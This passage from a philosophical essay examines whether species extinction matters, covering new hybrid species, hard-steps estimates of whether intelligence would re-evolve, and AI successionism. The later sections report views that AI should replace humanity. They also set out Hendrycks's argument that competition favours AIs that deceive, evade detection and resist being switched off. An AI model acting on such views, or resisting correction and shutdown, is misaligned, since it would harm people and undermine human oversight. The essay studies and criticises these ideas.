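Chris Thomas, a biologist at the University of York, argues in *Inheritors of the Earth* (2017) that new species need not take so long to form. People have carried plants and animals around the world, and many regions now contain more species than they did before. Some newcomers also cross with local species and produce new ones. Oxford ragwort, which came to Britain from Sicily, crossed with common groundsel to produce York groundsel, which botanists found in York in 1979. Thomas estimates that more new plant species have appeared in Europe in the past three centuries than are recorded as having died out there.

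This is the best evidence for premise 5 on a human timescale. It also corrects a bias, since a conservationist who counts every extinction and ignores every new species will overstate the net loss. Someone who dismisses the York groundsel because people had a part in its origin also assumes that a landscape has one correct state.

The number of species can nevertheless rise in each region while falling worldwide. For example, two islands might each have ten plant species found nowhere else. If ships bring the same six mainland weeds to both, and each island loses three of its own plants, each will have thirteen species, but the world will have six fewer. *Lost, gained, and regained functional and phylogenetic diversity of European mammals* describes extinctions as losses to the tree of life, and introductions as changes in where its lineages live. Introduced animals can still be valuable,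 because a similar species may be able to fill the ecological role of a native grazer or predator that has died out.

New hybrid species are also poor replacements for most extinct species. Plants hybridise readily, but large mammals seldom form new species this way, and a groundsel species a few decades old represents almost no evolutionary history compared with a lost order of mammals. New species can need protection as much as old ones. The York groundsel disappeared from the wild within a few decades of its discovery, and conservationists reintroduced it from stored seed in 2023.

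Thomas does not advocate the natural-history argument. A well-known 2004 study he led estimated that by 2050 climate change could commit 15 to 37 per cent of the species in its sample to eventual extinction. His evidence supports the mildest conclusion, that species loss matters somewhat less than conservationists suppose because gains partly offset it.

### Being glad of the asteroid

Mammals lived alongside the dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, mostly as small animals. Whales, elephants and apes evolved only after the asteroid struck 66 million years ago. Humans probably would not exist without that mass extinction, so it can seem ungrateful, or even inconsistent, for them to call mass extinctions bad.

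It is plausible that humans would not exist without the end-Cretaceous impact, though nobody can rerun history to check. But humans owe their existence just as much to extinctions that did not happen. If another large asteroid had struck ten million years ago, it might have wiped out the apes from which people descend. The fact that one catastrophe happened to lead to us gives no reason to expect good results from catastrophes in general.

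A woman whose parents met in a refugee camp after an air force bombed both their towns would never have been born without the bombing. She can be glad to be alive, and glad that her parents met, without thinking that the pilots were right to bomb the towns. If anything could justify the bombing, it would be what the pilots and their commanders had reason to believe at the time, and they had no reason to expect her birth. The asteroid impact is not even something that could be justified, because nobody chose it.

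Her gladness is also poor evidence about whether the bombing made the world better. Without the bombing, her parents would probably have married other people, and their children would have been glad of the peace. People tend to be glad of the events that led to their existence, whatever those events were. If intelligent beings evolved after a catastrophe had killed all humans, they might be grateful for it too, but that should not persuade anyone alive today to cause one.

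Advocates sometimes describe later species as compensation for those that died out. Compensation in the ordinary sense goes to whoever suffered the loss. A landlord who burns down an occupied house and builds better flats on the site helps the new tenants but doesn't compensate the people who died in the fire. Proyect's parody about bombed cities is absurd for the same reason. The victims of a human-caused catastrophe would gain nothing from species that evolved ten million years later, just as the Cretaceous dinosaurs gained nothing from the evolution of elephants.

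An advocate can avoid this objection by adopting an impersonal view, on which the amount of good in the world matters but not who enjoys it. A later species can then make up for an earlier one even though it compensates nobody. This is the strongest form of premise 5, and it suits anyone who values biodiversity for its own sake, because most of them do not think that value belongs to any individual. Applied to people, though, the view permits killing whenever enough happy replacements will follow, which few who hold an impersonal view would accept without conditions. The advocate must also show that the replacements will arrive, which for people depends on whether anything like them would evolve again.

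### Whether intelligent life would evolve again

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly half of the 10 billion years for which the Sun burns steadily. Biological evolution and the ageing of stars are unrelated, so one would not expect them to take similar amounts of time.

Carter considered how long intelligent life usually takes to evolve. If it usually took far less time than a star lasts, people should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an unexplained coincidence. He therefore concluded that it usually takes far longer than any star lasts. On nearly every planet, time runs out before intelligent life evolves. Any observers who do exist must have evolved within the time available, and their evolution probably took up much of it.

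Carter attributed the difficulty to one or more hard steps, evolutionary changes that intelligent life requires. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), his later update, calls a step hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time". If there are *n* such steps and a planet stays habitable for a time *L*, the probability that all of them are complete by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. The more steps there are, the later the last one tends to come, and a planet that completes them all in time has on average *L*/(*n* + 1) of its habitable period left. Carter's original figures put the present about halfway through Earth's habitable period, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models give complex life only about another billion years out of some 5.6 billion, which suggests four or five.

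The economist Robin Hanson compared this to a person who has an hour to open several combination locks by trial and error. If some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, hardly anyone succeeds. Among the few who do, both kinds take about the same time, because anyone who is slow on either kind fails to finish within the hour. We can therefore infer little about how hard a step in the Earth's history was from the time it took.

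Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tested the idea using fossil-record dates for four steps: the origin of life, complex cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. For each step, they allowed typical waiting times of up to ten billion billion years and gave every order of magnitude the same initial weight. They then used the dates to update those weights, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every step succeeded.

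Before the update, there was an 18 per cent probability that the rates would give a planet like the Earth a better than 1 per cent chance of producing intelligent life in time. Afterwards, that probability was only 0.03 per cent. The dates ruled out very fast steps but could not rule out extremely slow ones, so the result depends heavily on the initial range of rates, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. Evidence that one of the steps had a second, independent origin would show that it is not extraordinarily rare. Biologists have already shown this for many-celled life, which appears to have evolved more than 40 times.

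If humans alone died out, complex cells, sexual reproduction and large-brained animals would still exist, so evolution would have to repeat only the final step. If that step is hard in Carter's sense, it typically takes longer than the Earth's whole habitable life, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put at about 5.2 billion years. The chance that it would happen in the remaining billion years is then at most 1 − e^(−1/5.2), or about 17 per cent. If the typical wait is 100 billion years, the chance is about 1 per cent. However, this calculation treats the step as all or nothing, so it ignores any head start that surviving apes might have.

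Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may be no hard steps. The main evidence for hard steps is that changes such as the origin of complex cells seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest that such a change may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out and leaving no recognisable fossils. Or the first lineage to make the change may have taken up the available resources and prevented later ones from getting started. Humans may be an example of this, if they helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction.

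On this view, intelligence came late because conditions on Earth did not allow it earlier. People need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen, which has been reliably present only for about the past 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the planet's history. Fire needs even more. Each change may have been fairly likely once conditions allowed it. Mills and colleagues claim to have formulated a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it. They predict that astronomers will find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

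Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* takes the theory to imply that if people went extinct, some other intelligent life could readily emerge in their place. How readily is uncertain. There has been enough oxygen for some 400 million years, and in that time only one species is known to have built an industrial civilisation. Mills and colleagues point out that an earlier one might have left no clear trace, but there is no positive evidence that any existed. If the typical wait were about 400 million years, the chance of another such species within the next billion years would be roughly 92 per cent, but the wait would be over 1,300 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. This estimate is a guess from a single case, and Carter's reasoning explains why a single case that includes the observer is unreliable.

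The two models are partly compatible. In his Overcoming Bias post *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson argues that about three to nine hard steps explain most of the relevant facts reasonably well, and that fewer would be enough if some of the time was spent waiting for suitable conditions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried a version in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen. This made faster rates more likely, but there was still a probability of over 60 per cent that the rates were slow enough to give intelligent life less than a one in a trillion chance of arising.

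Someone who thought the models equally likely would conclude that, if humans died out, there would be at least a 45 per cent chance that no comparable species would ever evolve on Earth. That is far from the reliable recovery premise 5 describes. But if Mills and colleagues are right, the premise weakens one reason for preventing extinction. A person who holds the further-loss view because they value science or moral thought in general should regret human extinction less if another species would eventually take these up, though they should still count the hundreds of millions of years in between as a loss. On an equivalence view, a later species would make no difference to how bad human extinction is.

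### Whether other life would be better off without people

In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the philosopher Paul Taylor argued that other living things would very probably benefit if humans disappeared. From their standpoint, he wrote, the end of the human epoch would most likely be greeted with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'" The destruction of habitats and pollution of rivers would stop, and wild communities would gradually return to health.

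For many wild species this is probably right, provided that people disappear without wider destruction. A nuclear war or a runaway release of greenhouse gases would also kill off many other species. Dairy cows, dogs and house sparrows depend on people to varying degrees, as do species that survive only in captivity, such as some of Ecuador's frogs. Nobody would be left to deflect an asteroid either. Faria and others who worry about the natural suffering of wild animals might also doubt that more wilderness would give the animals in it better lives.

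Even if Taylor's claim is true, it doesn't follow that people may cause or allow human extinction. A rich man's heirs may gain from his death, but that doesn't entitle them to kill him or refuse to call an ambulance. Taylor's view gives humans the same inherent worth as other living things, and he tried to reconcile respect for nature with human rights. Most of the gains he described would also come without anyone dying if people cleared less forest and polluted fewer rivers.

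It is also difficult to cite Taylor in support of the natural-history argument. Taylor expected other life to gain from human extinction because he thought that the destruction people cause seriously wrongs other living things. If he was right about that wrong, there is a strong moral reason to stop human-caused extinctions now, which the natural-history argument denies. If those extinctions do not matter, ending them is no benefit, and Taylor's reason for welcoming the end of the human epoch disappears.

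## Replacement by AI described as the next stage of evolution

AI successionism is the view that AI should, or may acceptably, replace humanity. Its supporters often call this the next step in evolution. They are then applying the natural-history argument to humans, the one species that Pyron exempted from it. If people died out, evolution might need hundreds of millions of years to produce a comparable species, and might never do so. AI successionists expect a successor much sooner, because companies are already trying to build one.

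### What successionists want, and how many there are

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has asked why AIs that become smarter than people should not also become more powerful. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* carries extracts from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, for which Sutton gave an interview. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Price calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. That headline hardly fits Sutton, who spoke openly and expressed indifference to human DNA rather than a hope that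 people would die.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so far superior to people that they would want it to replace them. *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Sigal Samuel, Vox, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held on the idea in New York in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further, perhaps people should let it. He told his audience that they could tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions".

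A 2015 dispute between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk brought the idea to wider attention. Page accused Musk of "speciesism", an unjustified preference for one's own species, because Musk objected to digital minds taking over. The fullest statement of Page's position comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, whom Hendrycks (2023) quotes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. According to Tegmark, Page thought digital life was "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". This is Tegmark's wording, and Page may have put it differently.

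Nobody has counted successionists. Vox calls the view highly influential and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, for example, went to say he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told Carson it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If that is true, successionism is rare elsewhere.

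Even a rare view can matter if the people who build advanced AI hold it. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun says few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs may shape decisions that affect everyone. She finds it troubling that prominent figures cannot agree that humans should stay in control.

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, a popular interview show about technology, had said about the risks of AI. The latest version covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's opinions into conclusions and supporting premises, and to class the conclusions as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, seven (about 3 per cent), from six speakers, relied on the idea that AI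 makes humans obsolete and becomes a successor species. All seven were pessimistic.

Approval of succession was even rarer. One speaker argued that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by disease, because an AI would probably have some higher purpose and interesting things would keep happening in the universe. Four speakers were comforted that machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and someone who privately welcomes succession may not say so to a large audience. Still, people in this group mostly mentioned succession because they feared it.

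Truong and colleagues also found that two thirds of the basic disagreements between optimists and pessimists about existential risk were over causes and forecasts, while 11 per cent were over values. Successionism is an exception to this pattern, since Page and Musk could have agreed on every forecast and still disagreed about whether to welcome the result.

### Whether succession is inevitable, and whether it would be good

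Sutton has argued separately that replacement by AI is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: humanity has no government or common view that could settle how AI develops, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

All four could be true and the outcome could still be terrible. People can predict that AI will replace humanity without recommending it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, has said it is conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", and he meant this as a warning.

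If succession were inevitable, arguing for it would also be pointless. Faggella's question about which successor would be worthy makes sense only if people can influence what happens. He could reply that some successor is inevitable but that people can still choose which one. That position is coherent, but it gives no reason to hurry succession, and he would still have to show that the successor would be good.

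Sutton's first reason is the weakest of the four, because people have sometimes held back from a technology even though there is no world government. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, for example, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. Holding back from AI is harder because it could bring far more money and military power than human cloning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress. OpenAI paused training its latest models the same month, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. One company's voluntary pause is evidence that developers can stop when they judge the danger serious, but much weaker evidence that all of them would.

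### Evolution as an excuse for the builders

Applied to AI, premise 2 becomes the claim that humans and the machines they build are part of nature. This is true in Mill's broad sense of "nature", but a treaty banning those machines would also be natural in that sense.

Some successionists try to avoid this difficulty by claiming that nature has a direction. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that urges people to develop AI as fast as possible. According to Vox, he describes the movement as having faith in the universe's drive towards increasingly intelligent systems. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber similarly finds comfort in a grand scheme that leads the universe "from lower complexity towards higher complexity".

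Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objects that such thinkers confuse evolution with progress and goodness. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, which infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and takes in the parasite. The fluke's life cycle is complex, but it does the ant no good. Evolution has also left people with a craving for sugar and a tendency to distrust strangers, both of which they have good reason to resist.

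Premise 3 is no more convincing for AI than it was for medicine. Species have often displaced their competitors in the history of life, but infanticide is also common among lions. Males kill their rivals' cubs and then mate with the mothers, which accounts for a quarter of cub deaths by one estimate that Hendrycks cites. The fact that infanticide is common in nature would not be a legal defence for a man who killed his stepchildren.

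"Evolution" is an especially poor excuse for building an AI successor to humanity because identifiable people would be doing it. Directors approve the budgets, engineers design the training, and both have heard the warnings, so they cannot claim ignorance. They would be causing the harm, not merely allowing it, so the stricter duty against causing harm applies to them.

A company director might answer that competitors will build the same system anyway. If so, one company's refusal changes little, and the director has less reason to refuse if only outcomes matter. But the same reasoning gives the director a strong reason to support limits that bind every company. Someone who lobbies against such limits cannot also claim that competition left them no choice.

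Sutton's comparison with children also gives his argument less support than it needs. Parents do not want a button that kills a disobedient child, but most would call the police if their grown son threatened to murder the neighbours. They have no right to accept the neighbours' deaths on the neighbours' behalf. If AI replaced humanity violently, about eight billion people would lose their lives or their future, and nobody has asked them whether they accept that.

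### Whether AIs would be descendants or competitors

Successionists call AIs our heirs or children. If they are right, replacement might be no worse than pseudoextinction, in which one species evolves into another, as *Homo erectus* perhaps evolved into later humans. Such a change is harmless because it doesn't require anyone to die early. Each generation lives out its life and has children, and the species changes so slowly that parents and their offspring always belong to the same species.

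AIs do inherit languages, knowledge and habits of argument from people, because companies train them on human writing. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would not mind if no humans survived, because in some sense the human spirit would live on in the machines.

An AI that learns from people has a real form of continuity with them, but it could still displace them completely. A young cuckoo fed by a reed warbler is not the warbler's descendant, and the warbler's own chicks are usually dead because the cuckoo has pushed them out of the nest. Similarly, an AI could learn everything it knows from people and then take the land and energy they need.

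Inheritance can also be partial. People outside Africa typically carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, so the Neanderthals left descendants, but it would still be odd to say that nothing was lost when the last Neanderthals died.

How closely succession resembles pseudoextinction depends on how it comes about, and especially on what happens to the people alive at the time.

| Route to succession | Closest biological comparison | People alive at the time |
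|---|---|---|
| People alter their bodies and minds over many generations | Pseudoextinction | Live out their lives and have children |
| People choose to have no children, and AIs keep their culture | Terminal extinction with a cultural heir | Live out their lives |
| AIs take the resources that people need | Displacement by a competitor | Die early |

Many transhumanists, who want people to live longer, think better and perhaps copy their minds into computers, hope for something like the first route. But a biologist at Faggella's symposium who looked forward to merging people with AI said that only a select group would make the transition, which would leave everyone else facing one of the other two routes.

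Vox rightly concedes that the human species has always been changing, since even the diet that came with farming reshaped people's jaws. This counts against the idea that humanity must keep its present form forever. It doesn't support the third route, because no rival replaced the farmers whose jaws changed.

### What a successor would need

Premise 5 is in one respect stronger for AI than for animals, because an AI successor could already exist on the day the last human died. It might also be better than people at science and moral reasoning. On a further-loss view that values those activities whoever does them, such a successor could remove much of the reason, apart from the deaths, to regret human extinction.

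Whether anything of value would continue depends on what the successor is like. Most people think a life can go well only for a conscious being, one that has experiences. Suppose machines filled the galaxy with observatories and concert halls but never experienced the stars or the music. Someone who thinks knowledge is valuable even when nobody is aware of it might find some value there, but Faggella could not, because his whole case rests on preserving consciousness.

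Nobody knows how to test whether an AI is conscious. Fluent talk about feelings would not be proof, because an AI trained on human writing would learn to talk that way whether or not it felt anything. If a proposed successor had a 50% chance of being conscious, replacing humanity with it would carry a 50% chance of ending consciousness everywhere except in animals, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

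Consciousness would not be enough to make AI a worthy successor either. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, points out that a conscious AI could suffer, for example from frustrated wishes or the threat of destruction. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. A civilisation of miserable machines would be worse than an empty planet, so a worthy successor would need experiences that are good on the whole, and presumably also relationships, curiosity and concern for others.

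A successionist could also argue from Premise 4. Two speakers in the study by Truong and colleagues argued that machines could survive over cosmic periods in which humans could not, because machines can hibernate and repair themselves. If people must disappear anyway, this is at most a reason to leave a durable successor when humanity ends, perhaps in a million years, and not a reason to bring that end forward.

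Even someone who cares only about the very distant future has little reason to rush. Hendrycks accepts for the sake of argument that AIs should spread through the universe, and estimates that each year of delay would put at most a few galaxies beyond their reach. A century's delay would then put at most a few hundred galaxies out of reach. If billions are reachable, waiting would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of a good outcome by only one in a million.

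### The charge of speciesism

Page's accusation of speciesism still needs an answer, because it does not depend on evolution. If a conscious AI had the same capacities as a person, it would seem arbitrary to value its life less because it lacked human DNA. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, has since made a similar accusation, which Nina Panickssery has disputed.

Samuel replies in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Since there is no cosmic point of view from which AIs could count for more, people need not apologise for wanting to survive. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks humanity must prove itself superior to deserve its place. But on its own it is too permissive, because a group that enslaved its neighbours could also say that it was valuable to itself.

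A more direct reply is that rejecting speciesism does not support succession. People who oppose speciesism towards cows want farmers to stop harming cows, but they do not want cows to replace farmers, even if the cows would be happier. Similarly, if conscious AIs ever exist, opposition to speciesism would be a reason to protect them from abuse and to protect humans from them. To get from equal consideration to replacement, a successionist must also claim that more capable beings may take the place of less capable ones, which most people recognise as a dangerous idea when it is applied within a single species.

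### Natural selection as a warning

The same natural history can also support caution. Hendrycks agrees with many successionists that evolution will shape AIs, and he expects them to be dangerous for that reason. In the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard account, natural selection requires variation among individuals, some resemblance between each version and the next, and traits that affect how widely a variant spreads. It does not require genes. AIs could easily meet all three conditions, since companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy the most successful.

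Hendrycks expects competition to favour what he calls selfish AIs, meaning AIs that behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they have selfish feelings. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught, the rival's AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. An AI that only seems useful will spread as well as one that is useful, and AIs that are hard to switch off will last longer.

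He supports this with the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of any trait. If *z* measures the trait and *w* is the number of copies that each variant leaves, the change in the average from one generation to the next is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is the effect of changes made in copying. If half of all AIs are reckless (*z* = 1), half are cautious (*z* = 0), and each reckless AI leaves 1.1 copies for every one a cautious AI leaves, then the first term is 0.025/1.05, or about 0.024. The reckless share therefore rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one generation, and it exceeds 99 per cent after 50 generations. AI generations can be very short, so this might not take long.

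The equation also applies when developers correct AIs. If developers retrained one reckless copy in ten to be cautious, the second term would be about −0.052, which outweighs the first. The reckless share would fall to 47.1 per cent in the first generation and keep falling. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that Lewontin's conditions do not by themselves determine what kind of AI will spread.

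Dogs vary, resemble their parents and differ in how many puppies they have, yet thousands of years of selection have mostly made them friendlier to people, because people did much of the selecting. People also choose which AIs to copy. Hendrycks would answer that competing companies choose badly, since each gains from performance and may gain from neglecting safety.

His historical evidence is that early systems such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that experts could inspect, while later systems learned for themselves in ways that even their makers do not fully understand. This supports the claim that companies have traded transparency for performance, but it doesn't yet show that AIs have become selfish. His conclusion is more plausible as a warning about what competition would favour if nobody restrained it, which is why he recommends regulation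 and constraints on what AIs may do.

If the warning is even partly right, successionists have a problem, because evolution is a poor way to obtain a worthy successor. Selection favours whatever spreads, and nothing guarantees that this will be conscious, happy or kind. Hendrycks adds that evolution would not be good for AIs either. Animals have put vast resources into claws, shells and poisons, often without leaving either side better off, and AIs could end up in similar arms races. Cooperation might benefit all of them, but any selfish newcomer could exploit a group of altruists.

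### Whether general intelligence endangers its owner

Klotz, who works at the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, uses natural history to challenge a more basic assumption, that general intelligence is the most successful adaptation evolution has produced. By general intelligence he means the flexible ability to solve many kinds of problems. He suggests that a cheetah able to reason about evolution might conclude that speed is the best trait. He thinks people may be making the same mistake about their own speciality.

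The longest-lived groups of organisms do not have general intelligence. Cyanobacteria have existed for about 3 billion years, sharks for over 400 million, and horseshoe crabs for over 450 million, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Klotz also cites research by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Large brains can raise a species' risk of extinction even though they help individuals survive, as another study found in birds.

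The comparison with horseshoe crabs compares a group of species with a single species. No living species of horseshoe crab is 450 million years old, and the group has lasted because new species replaced old ones. Humans also belong to an old group, the mammals, which have existed for over 200 million years. *Homo sapiens* is young compared with other single species, but that doesn't make it unsuccessful. The finding about brains concerns species that now face mostly human threats, so it may not hold for other periods or for humans themselves.

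Studying only the oldest living groups also introduces survivorship bias, as Klotz acknowledges, because it leaves out the groups that died out. Almost all extinct species lacked general intelligence too, so a biologist who studied only them might conclude, with just as little justification, that a lack of intelligence is fatal.

Klotz next treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The animals that survived the end of the Cretaceous tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Across mass extinctions, a wide geographic range best predicted a group's survival. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the factors that helped, and mammals developed larger brains only after the Cretaceous extinction.

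This is good evidence that a somewhat larger brain doesn't protect a species from an asteroid. It is weak evidence about general intelligence, because no species at those times had it. Klotz concedes that a sufficiently advanced species might do better, but calls this speculative. It is somewhat less speculative now that NASA's DART mission has changed an asteroid's path. Humans also have some of the traits he lists as helpful. Their size is a disadvantage, but they eat almost anything and live on every continent, largely thanks to their intelligence.

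His most important claim, which he calls the existential risk paradox, is that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it. People took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons. People can use the same knowledge to cure diseases or to create them, so he considers the danger part of general intelligence itself. An AI would inherit this danger even if it faithfully shared human values.

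The claim is too strong, because organisms without general intelligence can also destroy the conditions that they or others depend on. The reindeer on St Matthew Island destroyed their own food supply, though they were only one population, and a species spread across many islands would have survived. Cyanobacteria put oxygen into the air that was poisonous to much of the life that existed then, though they themselves survived. These examples still leave a narrower version of the paradox, because humans seem to be the first species that can endanger itself everywhere at once and within a few decades.

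A single case cannot show whether this is typical of intelligent species. Klotz suggests that the universe may appear silent because intelligent species usually destroy themselves, but admits that this is speculative. Carter's hard steps would explain the silence equally well, because on his view such species hardly ever evolve. Earlier humans enlarge the sample slightly, but none of them came close to building an industrial civilisation.

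The strongest objection, as Klotz recognises, is that intelligence can also prevent extinction. Five speakers in the study by Truong and colleagues argued that advanced AI would help people deal with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change. Klotz replies that intelligence seems to create such dangers faster than it provides ways to control them. The history of nuclear weapons gives this some support, since governments had them before any treaty limited them. But people can partly determine how fast they learn to control a danger, and slower development would give them more time.

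Klotz also answers the objection that he commits the naturalistic fallacy by drawing a moral conclusion from evolutionary facts. He replies that he is only questioning the factual claim, which people use to justify building AI, that general intelligence is obviously a great success. This is a legitimate use of natural history, and he rightly concludes only that the question is open. His evidence hardly affects a company's case for using AI to design medicines, because that case doesn't depend on any belief about the next million years. It matters more against successionists who expect intelligent machines to outlast humanity by cosmic ages, since the fossil record provides no support for that expectation.
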